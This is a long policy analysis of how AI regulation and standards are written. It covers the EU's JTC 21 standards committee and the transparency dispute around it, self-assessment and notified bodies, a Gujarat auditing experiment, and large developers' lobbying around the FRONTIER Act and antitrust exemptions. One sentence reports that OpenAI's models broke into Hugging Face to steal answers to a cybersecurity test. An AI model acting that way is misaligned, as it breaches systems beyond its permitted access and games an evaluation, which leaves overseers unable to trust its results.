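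The review covers whether a standard satisfies the law, and the Commission maintains that it has no power to interfere with the technical content beyond that. Suppose two ways of testing a CV-ranking tool for bias would both satisfy the Act, but one needs a data set that only a large recruiter owns. The committee chooses between them, and the Commission could accept either. Choices like this matter a great deal to an entrant, and no later stage is designed to check for them.

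### Two counts of the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched online for them. It found 143 people who claimed to be involved, many of them on LinkedIn. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, 13 came from civil society, and 29 belonged to none of these groups.

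In March 2025 the committee's Inclusiveness task group, whose chair came from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), launched a questionnaire on the nationality, gender and interests of the experts in the working groups. According to the European Commission, the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, in a written answer to the campaigners in January 2025, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

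The two counts are closer than they look. The online search found 65 people, or 45%, who worked for neither a company nor a consultancy. If all of them fit the questionnaire's categories, only seven of the 24 consultants would have to describe themselves as independents for the total to pass half. Self-employed consultants might well do that, whoever their clients are. The counts may therefore differ largely because of how consultants are classified, and neither shows whose interests the consultants represent.

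Each method also has its own bias. People who sell advice on the AI Act have more reason than civil servants to advertise their committee work. A questionnaire from a group on inclusiveness may attract answers from people who care about the subject. Its results are behind a login on an internal platform, so outsiders cannot check how many experts replied.

Both counts also give the same weight to an academic who attends twice a year and an engineer whose employer pays her to attend every week. A majority for industry also doesn't mean a majority for the largest developers. In the online search, more than half of the corporate experts worked for European companies in fields such as telecoms and medical devices, and most of these companies had a single representative. Nearly a quarter of the corporate experts, about thirteen people, worked for American corporations, which is roughly as many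 people as civil society had. IBM, Microsoft and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee. This count doesn't fully support the investigation's subtitle, which describes Big Tech as setting its own standards, though thirteen full-time professionals backed by a common employer's policy may well achieve more than thirteen campaigners.

Companies on the committee also want different things. Hallensleben told the campaigners that global players prefer European standards close to the international ones, and that many participants would rather describe best practice than set enforceable requirements. Such a loose standard is bad for job applicants, but it is cheap for both entrants and incumbents to meet. Consultants and testing companies have an interest in detailed requirements, which bring them clients. DEKRA, a German testing and certification company, had two people in the sample.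 An incumbent gains an advantage over entrants mainly when a standard is demanding and matches what the incumbent already does.

The global players did not get their way in at least one case, when the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management duty in Article 17 of the Act. Accepting the standard would have benefited companies that were already certified to it. Some of its definitions did not match the Act's, including the definition of risk. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, normally the organisation's own, while the Act defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

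JTC 21 wrote the replacement, EN 18286, in a working group with a convenor from Small Business Standards, an association that represents small firms in standardisation. The same group also handles the standards on risk management and conformity assessment, including some of the most expensive for a small firm to follow. The convenor runs the meetings and judges when the experts agree, so the role is a real counterweight to the large companies. But it doesn't bring small AI developers themselves into the group, and few of the firms that Kilian and colleagues interviewed took an active part.

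Public money helps pay for such counterweights. Each year the EU gives an average of €1.65 million to Small Business Standards and €1.37 million to ANEC, which represents consumers. ETUC receives €366,000. These sums cover all standardisation, from toys to machinery. At the salary assumed for one compliance officer in the 2021 cost study, ETUC's grant would pay for about six people. The Commission's evaluation found that the grants offset most of these organisations' costs, but that long procedures and uneven national participation still hold them back. The *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, which Small Business Standards published with two other business associations on 3 December 2026, calls for stronger representation of small firms.

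At a March hearing of the EESC (2026), an EU advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, Alejandro Moledo del Río of the European Disability Forum said disability groups also face financial barriers and unequal access, particularly at national level. He wanted an accountable body to write harmonised standards instead.

### Are harmonised standards law?

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it harder to treat these committees as a private matter. The first arose after an Irish builder, James Elliott Construction, used crushed rock containing pyrite under a youth centre in Dublin. The pyrite swelled and the building cracked. The builder's claim against the supplier depended partly on a harmonised standard for such materials, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret a text written by a private body. In October 2016 the Court held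 that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. One of its reasons was that the Commission closely monitors the drafting of these standards.

The second case concerned access to standards, which standards bodies sell. Two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, mostly on toy safety, and the Commission refused. In March 2024 the Court held that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

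The second ruling helps Shortlist's maker, which can ask for the text of a cited standard. But in the Commission's view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it. By that reasoning, EN 18286 is already part of EU law, and every other draft AI standard is still a private document. The public therefore gains the right to read a standard only after the committee has finished debating it, when the text is hardest to change.

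The *James Elliott* ruling also slowed the process. The Commission responded with new guidance for its officials and a stricter template for requests, among other changes. Closer review can delay citation, and in *Shaping the Future* (2025), CEN and CENELEC promise to draft faster but ask the Commission to speed up its own part.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for the affiliations of JTC 21's experts and the minutes of one working group. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July, arguing that if harmonised standards are part of EU law, the public should know who writes them. It wanted the Commission to publish affiliations, make consultants name their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. In August the Commission replied to the original request that it held no documents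 showing the experts' affiliations.

Anjinho (2025) opened an inquiry on 26 September, asking how the European Commission monitors the JTC 21 committee. The Commission replied that seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. It could not say how many of the committee's experts came from industry, because the online platform shows only which national body appointed each one. It also refused to treat minutes and drafts as public documents, arguing that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

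The complainant had suggested copying the rules for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that such a rule would exclude every company that sells AI systems and deprive the committee of technical knowledge. This is a good objection to that proposal, but it does not apply to publishing affiliations or clients, which would exclude nobody. The Commission's case against publication relied on the private status of the standards bodies and the possible effect on their business model.

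The written secrecy rule is somewhat narrower than the campaigners suggested. They quoted the code of conduct as an unconditional promise not to reveal who other participants are. The fuller wording in the Commission's reply applies that promise only when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and lifts it if the other person consents. In practice, members seem to read the rule broadly. One told the campaigners that they could not even discuss who was on the committee. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the committee's task group produces to keep outsiders informed, refers readers who want details of a draft to their national standards body, because ongoing projects are confidential. JTC 21 is still more open than most such committees. In autumn 2024 Hallensleben published an overview of its work, a step he called highly unusual.

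In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission's president that the reply had clarified a good deal but left important questions about transparency unanswered. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), which contains the letter, notes that the Court of Justice had never decided whether the public interest also covers agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

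The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without a finding of maladministration. According to her office's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she did so because the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve more of civil society. She also suggested how the Commission could press the standards bodies to be more open. Her office investigates EU institutions, so the decision clears the Commission's supervision but does not settle whether large companies dominate the drafting. Nobody can establish that without the information the complainant asked for.

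That information may yet become public. On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would require the standards bodies to publish a list of everyone who takes part in developing each standard, according to *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) by the Greek open-technology organisation ΕΛ/ΛΑΚ. Eight months earlier, the Commission had expressed reservations about a similar request. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal, and most of the AI standards may be finished before they do.

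### Speed against participation

JTC 21 has also been criticized as slow, and measures to speed it up tend to reduce participation. In October 2025, after the deadline had passed, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures for the AI standards. They allowed a standard to be published after a positive vote at the enquiry stage, without a separate formal vote, and assigned a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 to finish the six most delayed drafts.

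There is a strong case for this fast track, partly because a late standard leaves small firms with only the Act's general wording to work from. The Commission had also pressed the standards bodies to deal with the delay. The case against is that the formal vote gives national bodies a last chance to reject a text after the working group has dealt with comments, and that a small drafting group concentrates influence among people who could already afford to attend. ANEC, the consumer body, says that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency (CEN-CENELEC, *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*).

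A year after the decision to use the fast track, JTC 21 had finished only one of the standards, EN 18286. The fast track may have reduced participation, but it had not yet sped up the work much.

The October 2026 proposal aims to cut the average time for setting European standards from six years to four, partly through clearer deadlines, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). It would also let the Commission send requests to organisations other than the three official European ones. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, written for OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology, Adach (2026) expects open-source communities to benefit significantly. These communities include many small developers who cannot afford to sit on committees. But some of the additional organisations could be industry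 bodies in which the largest companies are strong. The Commission left ETSI, one of the three official organisations, out of its AI request, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had gained the upper hand there.

### Who does the checking

The maker of Shortlist, a CV ranker, decides for itself whether the product meets the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory calls self-assessment an important win for industry lobbyists, and large companies did want it. It also helps entrants, because a compulsory outside check would add a fixed cost. A government that wants independent checks of CV rankers has to accept a higher barrier to entry or pay part of the cost itself.

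Self-assessment works best when a product's defects are easy to notice. If a toaster catches fire, the customer complains and an inspector may visit. But an applicant whom Shortlist ranks 180th for no good reason gets the same rejection as other unsuccessful applicants, and neither the applicant nor the employer learns that anything went wrong. Market surveillance authorities can demand the firm's documents, but they need a reason to look at that firm.

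The standards themselves may do little to ensure good outcomes. Hallensleben conceded that standards bodies tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of a standard that might require a company to take steps to detect and correct bias in its data. The company could take every step and still sell a biased system.

Notified bodies are outside organisations that examine some biometric systems and much of the AI inside regulated products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, and both know that a body that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient competitor. Some of the Act's rules address this conflict of interest. A notified body and its staff may not help to design the systems they assess or offer consultancy that compromises their judgement. A maker may not apply to two bodies at once, and a body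 that refuses a certificate has to inform the others. For the Act's listed sensitive uses, a certificate lasts at most four years.

These rules cover side businesses and shopping around for a single certificate, but examiners still depend on repeat business from the companies they assess. In Europe's best-known failure, a French company made breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body kept approving its quality system, though one scandal isn't enough to establish how common such failures are.

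Having too few or too many assessors can also cause problems. If few organisations are approved, they can be strict without losing clients, but queues form, and an established company with a standing contract is likely to be ahead of a newcomer. If many are approved, queues shrink, but assessors compete harder for clients, which may make them less strict. New European regimes usually start with too few. The EU's present medical device law entered into force in May 2017, but the first assessor, or "notified body", was not approved under it until January 2019. An AI assessor likewise has to satisfy a national authority, and the Commission and the other member states then have up to two months to object.

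The late standards add to the demand for notified bodies. Makers of remote face recognition can do without a notified body only if there are standards or common specifications for them to follow, and so far there are too few. If that is still true when the rules start in December 2027, every such maker will need a notified body. A delay in one private organisation would then create business for others, some of which, such as DEKRA and BSI, help to write the standards. BSI is both the United Kingdom's national standards body and a company that sells assessments. Professional assessors are useful on a standards committee because they know which requirements can be checked, but they also gain when a standard requires an assessor.

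### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid the auditors

Economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India, to test what happens when inspected firms stop choosing and paying their inspectors. They published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Under the existing scheme, which began with a court order in 1996, plants with a high potential to pollute had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their air and water pollution and report to the regulator. Each plant picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee. Because the regulator could order a dirty plant's water and electricity cut off, plants had a strong reason to prefer auditors who found them clean.

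The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a different auditing system. They chose these plants' auditors at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of the plants. In the second year the auditors' pay also depended on the accuracy of their reports. The other 240 plants went on hiring auditors as before.

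The old system was largely corrupt. For particulates, the soot and dust in smoke, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the independent measurements put the share at 59%. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. Their honesty depended on who chose and paid them, since firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly on the plants the researchers had assigned to them than on the plants that had hired them.

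The plants then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system (a standard deviation measures how widely plants differ from one another). The average change was modest, but most of it came from the worst polluters, which had the most to lose from an accurate report. The regulator had begun to receive accurate reports, while the pollution limits and penalties stayed the same.

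The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements or the central fund. A related experiment in Gujarat, which the same economists published in 2018, suggests that checking more often is not enough. The regulator's own inspectors visited a random group of plants more than twice as often as others and cited them for more violations, but they were no better at finding the extreme polluters, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

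An auditor whose client can replace them faces the same pressure whether the client makes dyes or face recognition software. But the Gujarat reform relied on repeat measurements, which are harder to make for AI. A second team can repeat a smokestack reading in an afternoon, but it could recheck a bias test on a CV ranker only if the standard fixed the test data, the measure of bias and the acceptable result. If the standard instead requires the maker to have an adequate procedure for managing bias, two honest assessors can disagree about whether it does, and nobody can prove that a lenient one was lying. The people who write the standards therefore also decide, perhaps without meaning to, whether anyone will be able to check the assessors, although the Commission's checklist does call for reproducible tests.

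In 2015 the Gujarat regulator made it normal practice to assign auditors at random, although both plants and auditors had been comfortable with the old arrangement.

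## Do large developers want these rules?

In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Congress to require independent assessment of the most capable AI models, including its own. According to the entrenchment argument, a large firm gains from a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself, which would explain the request. But OpenAI and other large developers have also worked to block, weaken or delay AI rules in Brussels and the United States, and any account of what they want has to cover both the request and the opposition.

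### Why an industry might ask for regulation

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments can help firms by paying subsidies, keeping out new competitors, holding back substitute products and fixing prices. Firms use votes and money to seek these favours. They tend to win because each firm gains a lot, while each member of the public loses too little to take an interest.

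Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies this theory to AI and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. He recommends passing few AI laws and relying on general law, such as negligence, contract and fraud law. General law applies to everyone, so no single industry has much chance to write it.

Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), added a second kind of supporter in 1983. His example was the ban on Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers had a financial reason to keep it, since it closed their legal competitors for the day. The two groups didn't need to meet or like each other. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and large developers the bootleggers.

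Both theories make accusations easy, because almost any rule benefits some company that a critic can call a bootlegger. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss, tries to raise the standard of proof. It requires a critic who alleges capture to define the public interest in a way that evidence could contradict, show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. A company's support for a rule does not by itself meet any of these conditions.

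The book also distinguishes weak capture, in which industry influence makes a regulation worse but the public is still better off with it, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off with no regulation or a different one. Carpenter adds corrosive capture, in which an industry weakens rules. Stigler wrote mainly about firms that want regulation, but an industry can also capture policy by preventing regulation.

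### What experts reported in 2024, and what researchers have found since

Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande (2024) looked for capture in American AI policy by interviewing 17 policy experts. They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies had influence and how they used it. The experts named these channels most often:

| Channel of influence | Interviews that mentioned it (of 17) |
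|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture, for example by funding researchers | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status: officials deferring to prestigious companies | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

The study's 17 experts worried mainly that industry would bring about no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasized some goals at the expense of others. This is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's theory. The study reports their beliefs and predates all the events of 2026. It shows where to look for industry influence but does not measure how much effect that influence had.

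*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) later tested part of the information channel using documents instead of opinions. When an American agency plans a rule or asks for information, anyone can submit written comments. The study extracted the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than others, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied significantly more research and legal sources. A few organisations accounted for over half of the citations that commenters made to their own work.

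The study found little evidence that companies control the information through public comments alone. But a company that can telephone an official has less need to write a well-referenced comment, and the experts in 2024 had put agenda-setting and lobbying at the top of their list. Tran and her co-authors also cite research on other fields of regulation in which comments from businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules, so a short comment from a powerful firm may count for more than a long one from a university.

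### The summer before

Large developers' public message has changed more than once. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models. By March 2025, according to Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025), the top AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies for growth and beating China.

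In mid-2026 they moved back toward supporting limits on AI development. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause because AI was speeding up work on its own successors. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, might prevent this. In July, Fortune (2026) described how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. Hugging Face caught the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*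 (2026).

On 23 July, six US House members from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office describes it as part of a larger legislative package (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees the same day, according to the legislative tracker LegiScan (*US HB9925*, 2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

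The bill's duties grow with the size of the developer. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers, each of which also carries the duties of the tiers below:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
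| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain a licensed outside verifier for continuous assessment |

Revenue and spending totals cover the previous 36 months and include affiliated companies. A developer has to exceed both limits to move up, so a new company that had spent $3 billion on training but earned only $40 million would stay in the lowest tier. This helps entrants, but if such a company built a dangerous model, it would face only the lowest tier's rules.

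Shortlist's maker, which builds on another company's model, would owe nothing under this bill. A very large developer's costs would be tiny compared with its budget. If audits and verification cost $20 million a year, they would add 0.6% to the spending of a firm that spent the minimum of $10 billion over three years.

The loss of freedom would matter more to the company than the money. A verifier could see unredacted documents at any time and would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. Fines run up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for breaking an emergency order. The bill is closer to a compliance regime than California's SB 53, though it isn't one in the strict sense because it doesn't require approval before each launch.

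Developers would still have a good deal of say in the requirements. A new official in the Commerce Department would set minimum rules for safety frameworks, but each company would write its own framework and choose its own risk thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require frameworks to draw on widely accepted approaches, including the industry's own. Applicants for a verifier's licence would propose their own tests and methods for the official to approve.

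King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, considers this a strength because the law would not set technical standards that might go out of date. The risk, which critics also see in European standard-setting, is that "widely accepted" will come to mean whatever the leading companies already do.

The developer would also hire its own verifier, as Gujarat's plants hired their auditors. The bill does more than the old Gujarat scheme did to counter the pressure to please the client. Verifiers would have to show that they are independent of the AI industry, and would lose their licence if models they had verified proved inadequately safe, unless they had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether verifiers were still independent. But the bill would not assign verifiers at random,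 and there are so few very large developers that losing one as a client could ruin a verifier.

### September 2026 in Washington

On 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" before it adjourned (Lehane 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). He wanted common testing and independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reporting, and a duty for developers to watch for misaligned behaviour in their models and demonstrate that their safeguards work. He wrote that the rules should cover "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier and leave out start-ups, small developers and researchers. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, some of which, Lehane wrote, it had not supported in the past.

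In *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, an article for The Next Web, Stanciuc (2026) remarked that a company asking for regulation usually wants a particular kind. She lists a compulsory alignment check before deployment among OpenAI's requests, but Lehane's own text includes it only as something OpenAI had introduced for its Astra model. This matters because a legal requirement to pass a check before launch would have been the largest restriction on OpenAI's freedom.

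On 14 September, Gold and Wu (2026) reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that the chief executives appeared to agree on regulation but in fact disagreed. OpenAI was the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared those talks would let the industry police itself.

The next day Lehane told lawmakers at a round table that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for outside assessment. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reported that this was the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate. OpenAI supported only parts of the bill. Sina Finance's *OpenAI支持国会两党AI安全法案，首次赞成强制引入第三方* (2026), a Chinese news report, said Lehane meant the licensed verifiers, which would have the closest access to OpenAI's work.

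AI companies had also asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust liability so that they could agree to slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. As the headline indicates, the administration thought the companies wanted a barrier against competitors. Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence policy bill earlier in the year, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026).

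Two Republican senators attacked the idea on the same day Lehane spoke for outside audits. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, accused the chief executives of trying to "lock in our monopoly status", in his paraphrase. Josh Hawley said he would never let three or four of the most powerful companies in history "collude together". A Politico live update (2026) reported both remarks. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted whether companies were sincere in seeking both safety rules and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

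On 16 September twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to the Senate asking that "the government, not AI companies" set binding safety standards. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for compulsory independent audits and a federal law that left states free to go further. The campaigners and OpenAI therefore agreed on compulsory rules and outside assessment but not on who should write the standards, since OpenAI wanted to develop industry-led standards with other labs alongside the law. In Yandle's terms, the campaigners were Baptists who had recognised the bootleggers' interest in the bill and were trying to limit their influence over it.

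Five days later, AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported on an antitrust suit whose plaintiffs claim that the four companies had already coordinated to slow AI development and that paying subscribers may have suffered.

In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (26 September 2026), Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, argues that AI companies have made three requests that would each free them from law as it normally operates: immunity from the law against collusion, a special regulator for AI alone, and preemption of state laws. She thinks people in the industry grew used to special treatment when American law shielded internet platforms from most liability, and that many of them know little about law. She also sees a financial motive, arguing that immunity could be worth trillions of dollars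 and that a new regulator is easier to control than an old one.

Teachout would strengthen liability, consumer protection and the powers of state attorneys general, and add safety laws. If many bodies can enforce the law, a company that captures one still faces the others. Like Teachout, Dickinson distrusts AI-specific regimes because companies can capture them, but he wants less law rather than more enforcement.

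The weakness of relying on liability is that courts act after the harm. A suit for damages means little if a disaster costs more than the company owns, and few investors can price a risk that has never happened. The evidence that companies asked for an exemption is weaker for liability than for antitrust. Teachout infers from the companies' other requests that they want to escape liability for harm, but Lehane's text contains no request for such an exemption, and the FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws.

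Senator Josh Hawley promoted a forthcoming bill at a hearing on 30 September that would make technology firms liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). That put him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

### The companies' own reasons

Lehane's main reason for wanting rules was the speed of AI progress. He wrote that AI agents could already do some research tasks that take skilled people several days, and that governments needed safeguards before the technology outgrew them. He also argued that strong rules would help sales, because people and institutions won't adopt AI they don't trust. He anticipated the entrenchment argument too, replying that laboratories now set their own rules for the most serious risks, so public standards would reduce the concentration of power.

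A further reason is that no company wants to slow down alone. Axios compared the labs to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had held back together. A cautious lab would lose customers and researchers to a careless one, so a company might sincerely ask for a rule it would not follow voluntarily. According to Fortune, the labs therefore wanted a neutral, government-backed system to verify that everyone was slowing at the same time.

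The same logic supports some antitrust relief. Felstead (2025) argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that joint testing, shared information and pooled resources could reduce catastrophic risk, but that fear of antitrust action might deter labs even from clearly useful cooperation. He wanted antitrust policy to allow such cooperation without giving up its core principles.

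Sharing a test result is different from agreeing to postpone products, though. If four labs delay their next models by a year, each saves the cost of training and keeps selling its current model without fear that the others will overtake it. Customers wait longer for a better model, but the public may also be safer. One agreement can have all these effects, so proof that the companies would profit doesn't show that their safety concerns are false.

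Ferguson's view of the market makes the commercial motive more plausible. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Casper, 2026) reported that in August he called competition among language-model developers "pretty ferocious" and saw the biggest competitive risks in AI elsewhere, in areas such as chips. Leading firms under that much pressure have more to gain from limiting competition with one another.

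A slowdown could help or hurt entrants. If it bound only the companies that signed on to it, smaller rivals would have time to catch up, which gives the signatories a reason to want government to bind everyone. A limit on all developers could freeze the present ranking. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks. Some business lawyers doubt that an exemption is necessary. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) debates whether existing law can already distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from a cartel.

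### When large developers fought the rules

Before 2026, large developers more often tried to avoid binding rules than to obtain them. OpenAI argued in a 2022 paper sent to EU officials that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, *Time* reported in June 2023. During the same period, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was calling for licences in Washington. The final AI Act left general-purpose models out of the high-risk category and gave them separate duties.

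The argument was reasonable, since the danger often depends on the use, but it also suited large developers at the expense of small ones. If a model counted as high-risk from the start, its developer would have to do more of the testing and documentation. Under the final Act, the firm that turns the model into a CV ranker, such as Shortlist's maker, must do most of that work.

European companies lobbied too. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The same month Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The postponement that followed in 2026 helps both incumbents and entrants for a while. But incumbents can also gain by slowing the regime down, because grandfathering lets them put more exempt products on the market with every month of delay.

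The clearest American case is SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions from developers of the most expensive models and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it in 2024, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle such regulation. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Many start-ups and investors also opposed the bill, though its training-cost threshold exempted small developers.

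In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political group, Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured lighter AI rules. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026) reported that, with Congress deadlocked, OpenAI's Lehane was also lobbying state legislatures for safety laws the industry could accept, a plan he called "reverse federalism". Lehane's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) describes the states building a common baseline that can become a national one.

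Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that often criticises OpenAI, told Politico he was pleasantly surprised that the company had endorsed Illinois' approach, which includes compulsory outside audits. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI also pushed to toughen a California law that it had originally opposed. OpenAI has changed its position often enough that it may do so again, so its current support for a rule is weak evidence that it will defend that rule later.

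### Who asked for what

| Request | Who made it | Likely effect on entrants | Effect on large developers' freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models not high-risk as such (EU, 2022) | OpenAI | More work for firms that build products on the models | Wider |
| Reject SB 1047 (California, 2024) | OpenAI, Google, Meta, many start-ups | Small, as the bill covered only costly models | Stays as it was |
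| Two-year pause in parts of the AI Act (2025) | Heads of over forty European firms | Relief for now, but more exempt rivals later | Wider for a time |
| Compulsory national rules for the best-funded labs (September 2026) | OpenAI | Little cost until a developer grows large | Narrower |
| Licensed outside verifiers (September 2026) | The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, with OpenAI's support | None below the top tier | Narrower |
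| Antitrust exemption for an agreed slowdown (2026) | AI companies | Time to catch up if the agreement binds only its members; a frozen ranking if it binds everyone | Wider |
| Government-written standards and compulsory audits (September 2026) | Twenty civil society groups | Depends on who is covered, which the letter leaves open | Narrowest |

Stigler's theory predicts that large developers would ask for rules that burden small rivals, and mostly they have not. OpenAI asked Congress to exempt start-ups, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its size limits but not lower them, so a company that wanted the law to cover smaller rivals would have to go back to Congress. Exempting start-ups may be an easy concession, since few of them could afford to train a frontier model anyway, but it still leaves large developers without the barrier the theory predicts they would want. They have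 more often asked for rules that protect their own freedom of action, sometimes in ways that hurt the small firms that build on their models.

### Do any of these cases meet the test for capture?

Suppose the public interest in frontier AI means lowering the risk of catastrophe while keeping the market open to new developers. People can dispute that definition, but it is specific enough to check the cases against.

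The AI Act's treatment of general-purpose models meets part of the test. OpenAI's paper shows intent and action, and the law moved in the direction the company wanted. But other companies and several governments also pressed for light rules on these models, so OpenAI's influence is hard to isolate. Legislators also added a chapter of duties for such models, so they did not simply give way.

SB 1047 comes closer to corrosive capture. The bill would probably have reduced risk at little cost to entrants, and the legislature passed it, but the largest developers openly opposed it and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. This would be corrosive capture if their opposition caused the veto. Newsom said he vetoed it because a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. That may not have been his real reason,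 but start-ups, investors and some members of Congress also opposed the bill, so the causation part of the test remains unproven.

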